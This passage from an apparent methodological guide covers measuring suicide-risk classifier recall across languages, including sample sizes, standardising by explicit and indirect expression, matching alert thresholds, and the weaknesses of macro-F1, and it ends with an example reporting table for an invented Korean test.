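If a company expects 90% recall and wants to estimate it within 5 percentage points, it needs 139 risk cases. At a base rate of 0.05%, it would have to read about 278,000 random messages to find them. It needs 246 cases if it expects 80% recall and 385 if it expects 50%. The languages the classifier handles worst therefore need the most labelled cases, although they often have the fewest available.

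A test needs about 200 risk cases in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 90% recall in one language and 80% in the other. A translated test set needs fewer because it compares results on the same cases in both languages.

A sample sized for the average language would leave many languages with too few cases. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes the same problem in a test for several infections. Using an average prevalence of 10%, the researchers calculated that they needed 1,383 people. That didn't guarantee enough cases of the rarer infections, so they planned to add stored and artificially prepared samples. A company could similarly add old or synthetic messages, but should report the results on them separately.

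### Comparing similar cases

Suppose a classifier finds 95% of explicit risk cases and 40% of indirect ones in every language. Its overall recall is 78.5% in a language where 70% of cases are explicit, but 56.5% in one where only 30% are. It detects each type of case equally well in both languages, but misses about twice the share of people at risk in the second.

Epidemiologists handle such differences by standardising, which means calculating what each group's overall rate would be if all groups had the same mix of cases. Standardising can change which group has the higher rate. In the next example, the classifier is slightly better at both kinds of case in Language B.

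| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, explicit cases | 95% | 98% |
| Recall, indirect cases | 40% | 45% |
| Share of cases that are indirect | 30% | 70% |
| Overall recall | 78.5% | 60.9% |
| Recall standardised to half explicit, half indirect | 67.5% | 71.5% |

A company that looked only at overall recall might spend money on more training data in Language B when it needs a classifier that is better at detecting indirect expression in both languages. But publishing only the standardised figure and declaring the languages equal would also be wrong, because nearly four in ten people at risk in Language B still get no banner. Any minimum recall should therefore be checked against the overall figure.

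Recall should also be compared within each level of severity, because one language's test set may contain more people with a plan and another's more people with a passing wish to be dead. But dividing 139 cases by three severity levels and two kinds of expression leaves only about 23 in each group, and a recall of 90% then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

Teams should decide which cases are indirect before anyone sees the classifier's results. Native speakers need to make that decision, because an idiom that plainly refers to death in Hausa may look indirect in English translation.

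### Matching the number of alerts

Recall also depends on how much the classifier flags. In the Lebanese study, the best English model flagged 22 of the 60 test calls and the best Arabic model flagged only 15. If the Arabic model had flagged seven more calls at a lower threshold, its recall could have been anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on which calls they were.

It is fairer to set each language's threshold so that the same share of people without risk is flagged, and then compare recall. Matching alert rates, as described earlier for languages without labelled cases, gives nearly the same result, since the two rates are close. In the example with a million conversations, the alert rate is 0.50% and the false-positive rate is 0.46%. A company should choose the rates in advance, perhaps 0.5%, 1% and 3%, so that nobody can later pick the rate that makes the gap look smallest. It should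 also report recall at the thresholds it uses in practice, because those determine who gets help.

### Why macro-F1 can mislead

Researchers often rank classifiers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for positive cases and the F1 score for negative cases.

Ma and colleagues found that macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for positive and negative cases, can hide complete failure. One of their Arabic models flagged none of the high-risk calls and still had a macro-F1 of 41%. Its F1 was zero for positive cases but 82% for negative ones, because 42 of the 60 calls were negative. In the test of milder suicidal thoughts, another model flagged every call and had a macro-F1 of 34%. A reader who saw only these two macro-F1 scores couldn't tell which model had flagged no calls and which had flagged all of them.

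The measure is even less suitable at realistic base rates. Here are four classifiers tested on a million conversations with 500 risk cases:

| Classifier | Risk cases found | False alarms | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags no one | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Low threshold | 400 | 4,600 | 57% |
| High threshold | 200 | 200 | 72% |
| Flags everyone | 500 | 999,500 | 0.05% |

A team that chose the highest macro-F1 would pick the classifier that misses 300 of the 500 people. For a banner, where one miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the low threshold is far better because it finds 200 more people, with 22 extra false alarms for each additional person found.

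Ma and colleagues recommend supplementing macro-F1 with recall and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Recall is essential, but the area is less useful for comparing languages because precision falls when risk is rarer. Two equally good classifiers will get different scores if the base rate of risk differs between their languages.

### What to report for each language

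A company could publish a table like this one for every language. The entries describe an invented Korean test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Positive case | Columbia level 1 or above, explicit or indirect |
| Readers | Two Korean-speaking clinicians, who agreed on 85% of the cases that either called positive |
| Test material | 1,000,000 conversations written in Korean by users |
| Flagged conversations | 5,000, including 400 risk cases |
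| Check for missed cases | 10,000 random unflagged conversations, including one risk case |
| Overall recall | 80% (95% interval 42% to 99%) |
| Alert rate and false-positive rate | 0.50% and 0.46% |
| Recall by expression, from a separate set of 200 native cases | 95% explicit, 40% indirect |
| Standardised recall, half explicit and half indirect | 67.5% |
| Conversations the classifier failed to score | 12, counted as unflagged |
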